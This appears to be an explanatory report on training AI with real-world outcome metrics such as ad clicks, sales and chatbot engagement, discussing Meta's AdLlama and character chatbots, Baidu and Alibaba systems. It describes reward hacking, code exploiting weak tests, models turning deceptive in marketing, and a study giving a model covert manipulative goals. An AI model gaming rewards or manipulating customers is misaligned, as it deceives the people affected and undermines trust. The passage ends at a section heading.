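# Real-world outcome metrics as rewards for AI in sales, marketing, persuasion and management

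## Background: outcome metrics as a test of success where quality is hard to judge

An outcome metric is a count or sum that someone records after an AI system has acted on people or on a market. Examples include clicks on an advertisement, purchases, return visits to an app, donations and a company's yearly profit. Businesses judged salespeople and advertising by figures like these long before there were language models. AI developers now use the same figures to train and choose between models, and some instruct a model to maximize a particular figure.

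Some of the most effective methods for training AI depend on scoring each attempt automatically. A computer can do this in mathematics and programming, but mostly not in sales, where two experienced managers can listen to the same call and disagree about whether it was any good. Sales, persuasion and management are all fuzzy domains, meaning kinds of work whose quality has no agreed, checkable standard. Outcome metrics are attractive in these domains because they can use facts that are on record, such as whether the customer paid.

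### How a checkable answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high score. For chatbots, the scores were at first based on people's preferences. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which they would prefer. Those predictions served as the chatbot's scores in training. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, the chatbot can produce answers that the reward model overrates.

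RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, meaning any procedure that scores an attempt without a person having to judge its quality. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models, gave the method its name. Its verifier is a function *v*(*x*, *y*) of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, which equals 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training maximizes the average of

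*v*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL

where KL measures how far the model has drifted from the version it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. About half of the roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a word limit.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a larger run at the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics a rule compared the final result with the known solution, and in programming a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases. Each answer's score *r* then became an "advantage" over the other answers to the same question:

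*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model slightly more likely to write what it wrote in the right answers and slightly less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference in score to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, identifies the main difficulty with verifiable rewards as the possibility that successes are rare, though these rewards are usually less noisy than human preferences.

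DeepSeek's training run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million scored answers. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the reasoning that led to it.

Even here, an answer can pass the check without being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the method's one remaining failure and gives the example of code that exploits weak tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, gives a more cautious assessment. It rates the gap between the check and the goal as low for mathematics with exact answers, low to medium for code, and medium for search questions, where the usual scoring by word overlap gives credit to imprecise answers. *Tulu 3* also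 reports that when training was pushed too far, models' average score across all tests tended to fall as they moved away from their starting point.

### Easy to check, hard to do

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned the success of this method into a general claim. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can soon see whether the site works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough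 set of tests does much the same for code.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be graded by degree rather than only as pass or fail.

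Calling this a law overstates the evidence. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, but he notes that a benchmark that didn't meet the first four conditions would have struggled to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI can be trained to do checkable tasks, but it includes few attempts at tasks that are hard to check.

### Good work, or a higher number?

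Sales, persuasion and management fail Wei's first condition. Guo and colleagues could not build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so for those tasks they relied on human-made examples and only a short period of RL. Will Brown (2026), a researcher at the AI company Prime Intellect, gives examples closer to commerce in his talk *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*. A program can check an agent's edits to a database by comparing the final state with the expected one, but when an agent handles a refund or buys something for a user, the completed transaction doesn't show whether it was the right choice or whether the agent dealt with the user's situation well.

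Simulated customers may not be a reliable way to judge sales skill. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of a sales agent, cites a benchmark in which models sell to simulated shoppers. Researchers scored the same models with two different simulators, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Which model counts as the better seller therefore depends heavily on the simulator.

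An outcome metric measures whether a number went up, not whether the work was good. A cash register counts as a verifier under the broad definition above, but it verifies only that someone paid. A support agent can raise this month's revenue by turning down every refund, and the accounts will record the rise correctly. In competition mathematics, a good score and good work are nearly the same thing, which is a large part of why verifiable rewards work there. In commerce they can differ, and how much they differ is an empirical question.

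The best-known argument for training on such signals anyway is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. They object that human raters judge an action before seeing its consequences, as when an expert approves a cake recipe without anyone baking the cake. They call this prejudgement and argue that it limits how well a system can perform, because the system cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

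Instead, they want a grounded reward, meaning a signal that comes from the environment itself. A tutoring system could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from resting heart rate and hours of sleep. A person's report also counts as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted. Their list of candidate signals includes profit, sales, visits and likes.

Silver and Sutton recognize that nobody wants a general assistant that optimizes a single metric. They propose that the reward should adapt to the user. A neural network would select and combine signals to suit the user's stated aim, then adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. They compare this to how people revise each other's targets when they notice someone gaming those targets, and they concede that the approach isn't guaranteed to work. They also accept that people have fewer chances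 to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own.

Their worked examples come mostly from health, education and science. In a fitness program, for example, the system serves the same person whose body supplies the signal. In sales, however, the customer supplies the signal and the seller sets the goal. The customer may also respond to flattery, which has no effect on a resting heart rate. The proposed correction is also weaker in sales, because the user whose satisfaction adjusts the reward is a seller who sees revenue rising.

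### Five properties of a useful metric

How much a model can learn from a metric depends mostly on five properties: how soon the result arrives, how much it varies by chance, how much each observation costs, how reliably the result can be attributed to the system's action, and how closely it matches what people want. Wei's conditions cover much of this, but his "low noise" condition combines how precisely a metric is measured with how well it reflects quality. A platform can count clicks precisely even when clicks are a poor guide to whether an ad is any good. Wei doesn't list attribution, probably because it is never in doubt in mathematics.

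The table applies the five properties to a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output against the expected output) and to three outcome metrics. The entries are rough judgments, and several could differ for a particular business.

| | Speed | Noise | Cost per observation | Attribution | Closeness to what is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Seconds | Almost none | A little computing time | Near complete | High if the tests are thorough |
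| Click on an ad | Seconds to hours | High per viewer, low over many thousands | One display of the ad | Good with random assignment | Low: people click out of curiosity or by accident |
| Sale | Minutes to weeks | High, since most visitors buy nothing | One real prospect, who may not return | Fair with random assignment, poor without | Medium: money changed hands, but buyers can regret it |
| A year's profit | A year | Very high | A business run for a year | Poor: rivals, staff and the economy all contribute | High for the owners, uncertain for everyone else |

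The main practical difficulty is that closeness improves down the table, from the click to the year's profit, while nearly everything else gets worse.

The speed of feedback matters even in programming. Guo and colleagues made little use of RL for software-engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long, and their model improved little on them. Noisy metrics also require many observations. Suppose 3% of viewers click on an ad and a better text would raise that to 3.3%. A common rule of thumb for experiments is to show each version to 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people, where *p* is the base rate and *d* the difference to detect. That is about 52,000 viewers for each text. For a purchase rate of 1% and the same 10% relative gain, it is about 158,000. A large platform can easily show an ad that often, but a small shop may never have so many visitors. Yearly profit provides far less data, with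 only one figure per firm per year.

The standard way to measure how much a product change affects a metric is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of the product and compares the metric between them. According to *Selling in the Wild*, a shop owner needs to know revenue per visitor with the sales agent minus revenue per visitor without it. Total revenue would credit the agent with sales to people who had already decided to buy.

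Outside a simulation, nobody can run the same business through the same period twice to compare the results of different decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes software that replays a simulated business up to a chosen morning and then runs four attempts from that point. All four share the same history and face the same random events, so any difference in earnings must come from their decisions.

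### Three uses of a metric

Reports of an AI "optimizing for sales" can refer to quite different procedures.

A **training reward** is a score used directly to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The reward in *RELATE* (2026), a system that writes advertising text, covers relevance, factual correctness, and the share of displays that lead to a click and then a conversion. Meta's ad writer AdLlama, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), was also trained on advertising performance.

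A **selection signal** decides which finished model or output to keep. A shop owner who compares revenue with and without a sales agent, then keeps the agent, uses revenue as a selection signal and does not change the model. Projects often combine selection with training. *Tulu 3* describes training on verified answers, testing saved versions every 40 to 100 steps, and keeping the one that did best on a separate set of tests.

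A **stated goal** is a metric that someone instructs a model to maximize, whether or not the model was trained on that metric. For example, profit is the stated goal when someone puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine and tells it to make as much money as possible.

An outcome metric can serve as a training reward, as a basis for choosing between versions of a system, or as a goal stated to the model, and each use supports different conclusions. A choice between two versions carries at most one bit of information about what the metric favors, so occasional selection shapes a system far more weakly than training on millions of scored attempts, though repeated selection can change it substantially. Giving a model a goal does not lastingly change it. If a model misbehaves when told to pursue profit, its earlier training had already disposed it to act that way when given that goal.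 This is not evidence that the model learned to misbehave by being rewarded for profit.

### Gaming the score, working on the customer, planning ahead

Reward hacking means raising a score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. For example, if parents pay their child for every finished book, hoping the child will come to love reading, the child soon learns to choose short books.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons. For example, a shop assistant who truthfully tells a customer that the expensive boots are waterproof is persuading, while one who says this is the last pair when there are a dozen more in the storeroom is manipulating.

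*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, and the study treats it as always harmful as a process because it disregards a person's ability to decide. Whether the outcome is also harmful depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

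An outcome metric does not capture this distinction, because it counts an honest sale and a sale won by claiming a false shortage equally. Whether the false claim is also reward hacking depends on what the owner wanted. It is reward hacking if the owner wanted customers to get suitable boots. If the owner wanted revenue, the metric is working as intended and the customer is the one harmed, so a metric closer to the owner's wishes would not help.

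European law draws a similar line. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on practices prohibited by the EU's AI Act call personalized advertising "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But they count it as exploitation when a system targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in dire financial straits. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, provided that the system's objectives and functioning are explained. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the prohibition on manipulative techniques applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. It therefore covers systems that learn a manipulative technique from optimizing a metric, even if nobody at the company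 chose that technique. However, the prohibition requires a likelihood of significant harm, and selling someone one pair of boots they don't need would probably not meet that requirement.

Agency pressure is the degree to which a reward or selection process favors systems that plan over many steps and act on the world to reach a goal. For example, a fruit picker paid by the basket has no reason to plan beyond the afternoon, but a grower whose income depends on the orchard's yield over ten years has to prune, replant and sometimes give up fruit now for more later.

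Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, state this contrast formally. In ordinary preference training, an episode is a single step in which the model responds to a prompt and receives a score. In what they call agentic RL, the model acts repeatedly, its actions change the situation it faces next, and training maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, Σ γ^*t* *R*(*s_t*, *a_t*), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a free sample might cost $2 now and bring a $5 sale ten steps later. With γ at 0.99, the sale is worth about $4.52 today, so giving the sample away is profitable, but a score based on the first step alone would include only the $2 loss.

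### The argument

These pieces combine into an argument about what training on outcome metrics will produce:

1. Training improves whatever developers can score cheaply and often.
2. Outcome metrics put a score on fuzzy work.
3. The outcomes depend on sequences of actions on people and markets.
4. So training on them favors agents that plan, and it favors manipulation where manipulation works.

None of the steps in this argument is secure as it stands. The evidence for easy, frequent scoring comes from mathematics and code, where millions of checks are nearly free of noise, and it may not carry over to a few thousand purchases. Outcome metrics do score work whose quality is hard to judge, but rewarding a score that is far from what people want may produce sales without good salesmanship. A year's profit clearly depends on sequences of actions, but clicks on a single line of ad text depend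 on them much less, so rewarding clicks should create only slight pressure toward planning.

Outcome metrics reward manipulation only where manipulation works, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a Google model. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, and told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition and not to deceive in another. The model could shift beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. If honest arguments sell as well as manipulative ones, rewarding a model for sales would not particularly favor manipulation.

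Together, the documented cases test all four premises, but no single case does. Simulated businesses give the most direct evidence about planning, and chatbots tuned for engagement or approval give the most direct evidence about manipulation. Advertising on a large platform is the natural place to test the first two premises, because clicks are plentiful and each ad is a single action.

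## Click-through rate: Meta's advertisement writer AdLlama

Since November 2023, Meta's tool for placing ads has included Text Generation, a feature that uses a language model to suggest other wordings for an advertiser's text. AdLlama is a version of that model that Meta trained on click-through rate, the share of an ad's displays that end in a click. Meta then tested AdLlama on real advertisers and a real audience, which few projects of this kind have done.

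### From old advertisements to a reward

Meta trained the feature's first models to imitate examples of ads rewritten to follow instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". A larger model wrote some of the examples, and hired writers later added others. None of the examples included data on which rewrites drew clicks.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes how Meta used click data to train AdLlama, with a method its researchers call reinforcement learning with performance feedback. The data came from an older feature that let advertisers write several texts by hand for the same ad, keeping the image, title and targeting the same. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that were shown at least 2,000 times. They paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred, which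 produced about 7 million pairs.

Pairing removes differences in click rate that have nothing to do with the writing, such as the large gap between restaurant ads and real estate ads. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

The reward model gives each text a score *r*. The scores turn into a probability that one text will beat another through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

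P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Two ads with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.3 gives the higher-scoring ad a chance of about 57%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

On pairs it had not seen, the finished reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than it sounds, because the recorded winner is often not the better text. Suppose one text has a true click rate of 3% and the other is 6.7% better, at 3.2%. With 2,000 impressions each, the better text will record the higher rate only about 64% of the time, so even a perfect judge of ad copy would be marked wrong on about a third of such pairs.

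In the RL stage, the language model received a human-written ad *x*, wrote a variation *y*, and got a score from the reward model. Training maximized the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL − α · length(*y*)

The KL term penalizes drift from the starting model, as it does in *Tulu 3*. Meta added the length term because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Meta stopped training before the text became repetitive or irrelevant while scores kept rising, a common result of optimizing too hard against a reward model.

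All the clicks used to train AdLlama came from earlier ads with text written by people, and no Facebook user saw the model's own text during training. The training reward was therefore a prediction of clicks. Although a click log counts as a verifier, this makes the method closer to training on human preferences than to checking answers in mathematics.

After training, advertisers still decide which of the model's texts the public sees. They can pick, edit, ignore or borrow ideas from its suggestions, and can run at most five texts per ad. The reward did not account for this choice. The researchers suggest that a later version could weight each text's click rate by how likely an advertiser is to select it.

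### Did the text earn the click?

Meta's researchers attribute the difference in clicks between the two ad texts in a pair to the wording. That holds only if both texts reached similar people, but Meta's delivery system tries to find the right audience for each ad, so the two audiences may have differed.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), most of them employed at Meta, examined 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on the platform. They compared the people who saw each version of an ad on dozens of characteristics, and 22% of the differences were large enough to matter by a common standard. In 3,204 experiments that compared an ad with no ad, the figure was 0.16%. Braun and Schwartz (2024), who are outside the company, also argue in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that A/B tests like these mix the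 effect of an ad's content with the effect of algorithmic targeting.

This imbalance probably affected AdLlama's pairs less than the average test, since the two texts shared their targeting and image. Burtch and colleagues found that it shrank considerably when both versions had identical settings, and they saw none in the 20 tests with the strictest setup. But the older feature also shifted displays toward whichever text was doing best, so a text could have won partly because of who saw it. If so, the reward model learned to favor a mix of good writing and favorable delivery. That may not matter to an advertiser who uses the same delivery system, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether training on clicks improved the model's writing.

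### The test on Facebook

Meta ran the test for 10 weeks, from February 16 to April 25, 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly assigned about half of them to AdLlama and the rest to the better of the two imitation models. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with the comparison model, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The *p*-value was 0.0296, so if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, since the standard error in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Before adjustment for the advertisers' past results and other characteristics, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama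 and 3.04% with the comparison model, a gap of 13%. Clicks per advertiser rose while impressions did not detectably change, which fits a real improvement in the rate.

Advertisers also created more ad variations with AdLlama, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8 with the imitation model, an increase of 18.5%. The number of ads stayed the same. Meta's researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better, which is plausible, though the model was not trained to appeal to advertisers.

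The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret. Meta's delivery system favors whichever variation performs best, so more variations give it more to choose from. Some of the extra clicks could therefore have come from more texts rather than better ones. The test can't separate these effects because it assigned whole advertisers to a model and compared their totals.

The test also did not compare AdLlama with human writers. Better evidence on that comparison comes from *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which tested machine-written product titles against titles written by merchants or the platform on Taobao and Tmall, Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites. Titles from a model that was only given a prompt got 9.83% fewer clicks than the human titles.

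The team's first attempt at click training used 50,000 pairs in which a machine-written title had beaten the human one in a live test. The resulting model won on only 42.1% of products. The researchers attributed this to noise in the data. Models trained on products with at most 100 page views picked the winner in a separate set of reliable pairs 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500. To reduce the noise, the researchers ran the same live test twice in parallel and gave half weight to any pair whose order differed between the two runs. They also gave more weight to pairs with a large gap in clicks.

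The final model won on 60.2% of products and drew 4.76% more clicks than the human titles in a two-week test. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt came from giving the model a successful title to imitate, which cut the deficit from 9.83% to 0.6%. Training on click comparisons then turned the remaining deficit into the 4.76% gain. Once the system ran on all of the platform's traffic, the gain in clicks was 1.11%.

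### What the click rate leaves out

The AdLlama test recorded clicks, impressions, ads and variations, but not purchases or profit. The paper nevertheless describes its result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which the test did not measure. Facebook advertisers bid for displays, so extra clicks may cost them nothing more, but those clicks are worth something only if some of the additional visitors buy.

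In search advertising, the advertiser usually pays for each click, so more clicks can help the advertiser but also cost it more. *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* tested a system in which a person and a language model write search ads together. Its ads outperformed those written by people or by standard models, but potentially at a higher cost per click. Chen and colleagues report that revenue per thousand displays at Alibaba rose by 1.02%, almost exactly the same percentage as clicks. This revenue is presumably the platform's income from advertising. Where advertisers pay per click, it would rise with clicks even if shoppers bought nothing more.

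An ad can attract clicks by saying clearly what is for sale, or by withholding it so that people click to find out. Click-through rate does not distinguish between the two, and Meta did not report whether AdLlama's ads were more or less accurate than the imitation model's, or whether the people who clicked were glad they had. Advertisers choose which text to run, which offers some protection, since a bookseller will notice if the model invents a discount. But the bookseller is less likely to reject an exaggeration that helps sales. Researchers have seen models become deceptive in their marketing when rewarded for simulated sales, but there is no published evidence on whether AdLlama did.

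### Why not train on sales?

Meta's researchers say in a footnote that the true goal is purchases and other conversions. They say they used clicks instead because conversions are so rare that their rate is much noisier.

Purchases are a noisier measure than clicks because they are rarer. A rule of thumb for experiments puts the impressions needed per version at 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the click or purchase rate and *d* is the difference to be detected. The 16 reflects a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the click rate is 3%, detecting AdLlama's 6.7% lift (*d* = 0.00201) takes about 115,000 impressions per version. If the purchase rate is 0.1%, detecting the same percentage lift (*d* = 0.000067) takes about 3.6 million, or 31 times as many. For a given percentage lift, the number needed grows almost in proportion as the event gets rarer.

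The training pairs would have the same problem. At these rates, a text with 2,000 impressions gets about 60 clicks but only 2 purchases. If one text in each pair were truly 6.7% better at selling, it would get more purchases than the other in only about 53% of the pairs that don't tie. Labels based on purchases would therefore be nearly random, and a reward model would need far more of them to learn anything.

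An advertisement's effect on spending is even harder to measure, because purchases differ in size. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms advertised through Yahoo. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and most reached at least hundreds of thousands of people. The study later appeared in an economics journal as *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015).

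Their worked example uses typical figures from the retailers. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must bring in an extra $0.35 of sales per person, which yields $0.175 in gross profit, 25% more than the campaign cost. The advertiser has to detect that $0.35 when the average person spends $7 at the retailer during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

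An experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect the effect of this quite profitable campaign 74% of the time. Measuring whether the ads were profitable is harder than detecting that they had an effect. Breaking even takes $0.28 of extra sales per person, so telling a 25% return from no return means detecting a difference of 7 cents. The last two rows of this table are calculated with the same rule of thumb, using the variance of sales in place of *p*(1 − *p*).

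| What the advertiser wants to detect | Typical level | Difference | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% more clicks | 3% of impressions | 0.2 percentage points | 115,000 impressions |
| 6.7% more purchases | 0.1% of impressions | 0.0067 percentage points | 3.6 million impressions |
| A campaign with a 25% return had any effect on sales | $7 per person, standard deviation $75 | $0.35 | 735,000 people |
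| The same campaign did better than break even | $7 per person, standard deviation $75 | $0.07 | 18 million people |

In the real campaigns, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. Only 3 of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return as high as 50% from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

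Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't, without running an experiment, is even less reliable. Advertisers target likely buyers, and Lewis and Rao calculate that even modest targeting can create a difference between the groups 600 times larger than the ad's effect. A reward based on raw sales records would therefore mostly reflect whom the advertiser had targeted. Lewis and Rao caution that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products, and a platform that pools data from millions of ads can learn things that no single advertiser can. Still, the difficulty of measuring an ad's effect on sales explains why a system that needs millions of comparisons uses clicks.

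Visits to the advertiser's site are an intermediate measure between clicks and purchases. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues (2012) compared several proxies for purchases across dozens of experiments. They concluded that optimizing on clicks "seems wrongheaded" and that visits to a well-chosen page of the site work better. However, they mainly studied whom to target, and a measure that identifies likely buyers may not identify good writing.

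The other option is to predict sales, as the Chinese search company Baidu did in *RELATE*. Its reward comes from a model that learns clicks and conversions together, so the plentiful clicks help it estimate the rare conversions. In a live test, the share of ad displays that led to a click and then a conversion rose 9.19% over an older ad writer. A model trained only to imitate good ads had gained 5.25%. So training on something closer to a sale is possible, at least for a company with Baidu's traffic.

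Baidu's researchers also added the parts of the reward one at a time, and their results are the clearest warning in this group of studies against rewarding conversions without also rewarding quality and variety. With a reward for length and format alone, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128%. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450%, but the score for semantic quality, which covers relevance, factual correctness and the avoidance of risky or misleading claims, fell from 0.881 to 0.658, and the ads became much more alike. The full system, which also rewarded quality and variety, raised the quality score to 0.939, but its predicted conversion rate was 0.203%, less than half the rate without those two rewards.

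More than half of the apparent selling power may have depended on worse or less honest ads. Alternatively, the unrestrained model may have found texts that the predictor overrated and real customers would have ignored. Baidu ran only the full system on live traffic, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, using conversions instead of clicks did not remove the need for separate checks on what the ads said.

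### When there are not enough clicks

Even clicks are scarce for a new product. Alibaba's international arm had this problem with an AI shopping assistant that offers users follow-up questions to tap on. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier system for the same task needed more than 20 million records of user behavior to train its click predictor. The Alibaba dataset had about 16,000 training examples.

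Their second objection, which more data would not have fixed, was that people can be tempted to tap a suggestion that turns out to be useless. One of their examples of a bad suggestion is a question about whether the shop has an iPhone 15 for one Philippine peso. Plenty of people might tap on that, but the assistant would have nothing to offer them.

The team used clicks only for the initial fine-tuning, which trained a small model on sets of suggestions in which a user had tapped at least one. For the RL stage, a larger language model scored each suggestion on whether the assistant can answer it, whether it is realistic, and whether it adds anything to what the user had already asked. The reward is the product of the three scores, so a suggestion that scores zero on any of them gets a reward of zero. The team then found the conversations in which the model's suggestions varied most in quality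 and trained the model on those again.

In a live test against a simpler RL-trained version, the system increased chat interactions by 6.81%, orders by 8.47% and the value of goods sold by 12.81%. The test used business metrics to compare the finished systems, but the training reward did not count clicks or sales.

This does not prove that clicks would have done worse as a reward, because Sun and colleagues did not train a rival model on predicted clicks. They say they lacked the data to do it properly. Their claim that the quality scores track online results is based on three groups of users. Like any reward model, the judge that set the reward can also be gamed. The team did find about 90% agreement between a judge and human annotators on 500 suggestions, but that judge was a different model, used to score the systems in offline tests. The study does show that a quality rubric can substitute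 for outcome data while they are scarce, provided that someone can define quality. That takes three criteria for a follow-up question in a shopping app, but it is much harder for an ad that has to make a stranger want something.

### A skill without a plan

AdLlama supports the idea that an outcome metric can improve a model's work on tasks where quality is hard to define. The model got measurably better at writing text that people click on, without anyone having to define good ad copy. But Meta had unusually favorable conditions. Advertisers had already paid for the displays, so the data cost Meta almost nothing extra. Very few organizations have comparable data. If the 2,000-impression minimum applied to all of the roughly 5.5 million texts in Meta's collection, they had received at least 11 billion impressions in total.

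This training created almost no agency pressure. Each episode was a single step, and nothing the model wrote changed the next ad it had to work on. The model also never received data on whether an advertiser chose its text or a reader clicked on it. Even a model that could plan ahead would therefore have gained nothing by doing so. The advertiser chooses the texts and the delivery system selects who sees them, so the model itself takes no action in the world.

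However, low agency pressure does not guarantee that a model won't manipulate people. A manipulative claim such as "Only two left" fits in a single line of text, and a model can learn that such lines earn high scores without predicting what happens afterwards. The one-step format rules out only manipulation that takes time, such as winning someone's trust in order to use it later.

Meta's researchers describe two extensions. The first is to repeatedly feed the results of AI-written ads back into training, so that the model could try styles no human advertiser had used. This would optimize more strongly for clicks, but each ad would still be a single message with no later turns. The second is to train customer-support agents on resolution rates or satisfaction scores. In a conversation, the model's first reply affects what the customer writes next, and the score may arrive only at the end.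 Unlike training on ads, this could reward the model for choosing a reply because of its effect later in the conversation.

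## Engagement: Meta's character chatbots

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nobody can mark a chat with an invented character right or wrong, so Meta judged the language model behind the characters by how much people used it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 15 versions of that model that Meta developed between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch on July 29, 2024, and eight after it.

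A user exchanges many messages with the same character and may return the next day, so rewarding engagement could favor planning ahead. Whether it did depends on the stage of development at which Meta used the metric.

### From one version to the next

Meta began work on each new version by collecting users' conversations with the current one. It filtered these for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and balanced the rest so that, for example, at least 10% were opening exchanges and no single character supplied more than 3%.

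Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and picked the more engaging of two possible replies. They also chatted with characters themselves, and while doing so ranked replies, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote weak answers. Meta filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, because a model trained on such pairs might learn only to prefer longer replies or those with more emoji.

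Meta trained a reward model on the annotators' choices, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as AdLlama. Its scores predicted which reply an annotator would find more engaging. Smaller models predicted whether users would, for example, write back within 10 minutes or tap a thumbs-up.

Meta then used rejection sampling. For each prompt from recent traffic, a model generated several replies and the reward model scored them. Meta added the highest-scoring reply to the training set if its score exceeded a threshold. It fine-tuned its open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B to imitate these replies, then trained it briefly on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly to fix safety and style problems. In the RL stage, the model generated new replies and Meta used their reward-model scores to train it further. Later versions used a variant of the method DeepSeek used for mathematics, which compares several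 answers to the same prompt.

A candidate that passed offline checks went into a seven-day A/B test, which typically sent 10% of traffic to the candidate and another 10% to the current version. Conversations after a release provided data for the next round.

### Breadth and depth

Meta compared the two groups on two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active:

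breadth = (1/*n*) · Σ_i [ (1/*D*) · Σ_d *Y*(*i*, *d*) ]

Here *n* is the number of users in the group, *D* is the number of days, and *Y*(*i*, *d*) is 1 if user *i* engaged on day *d* and 0 otherwise. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all:

depth = Σ_i *S*(*i*) / Σ_i *A*(*i*)

*S*(*i*) is user *i*'s total engagement over the week, apparently the number of messages sent, and *A*(*i*) is 1 if that total is above zero. The result of a test is the lift, 100 × (new version / current version − 1), calculated separately for each measure.

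Suppose four people have access to a character for a week. One sends 200 messages over seven days, one sends 20 over two days, one sends 8 in a single day, and one sends none. Breadth is (7 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 28, or about 36%, and depth is 228 / 3 = 76 messages. If the person who sent 8 messages stops using the character, breadth falls to 32% but depth rises to 110, although nobody has sent more messages. Depth can rise because casual users leave, so it means little without breadth. Because depth is an average, a few very heavy users can also raise it substantially.

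### Eight live tests

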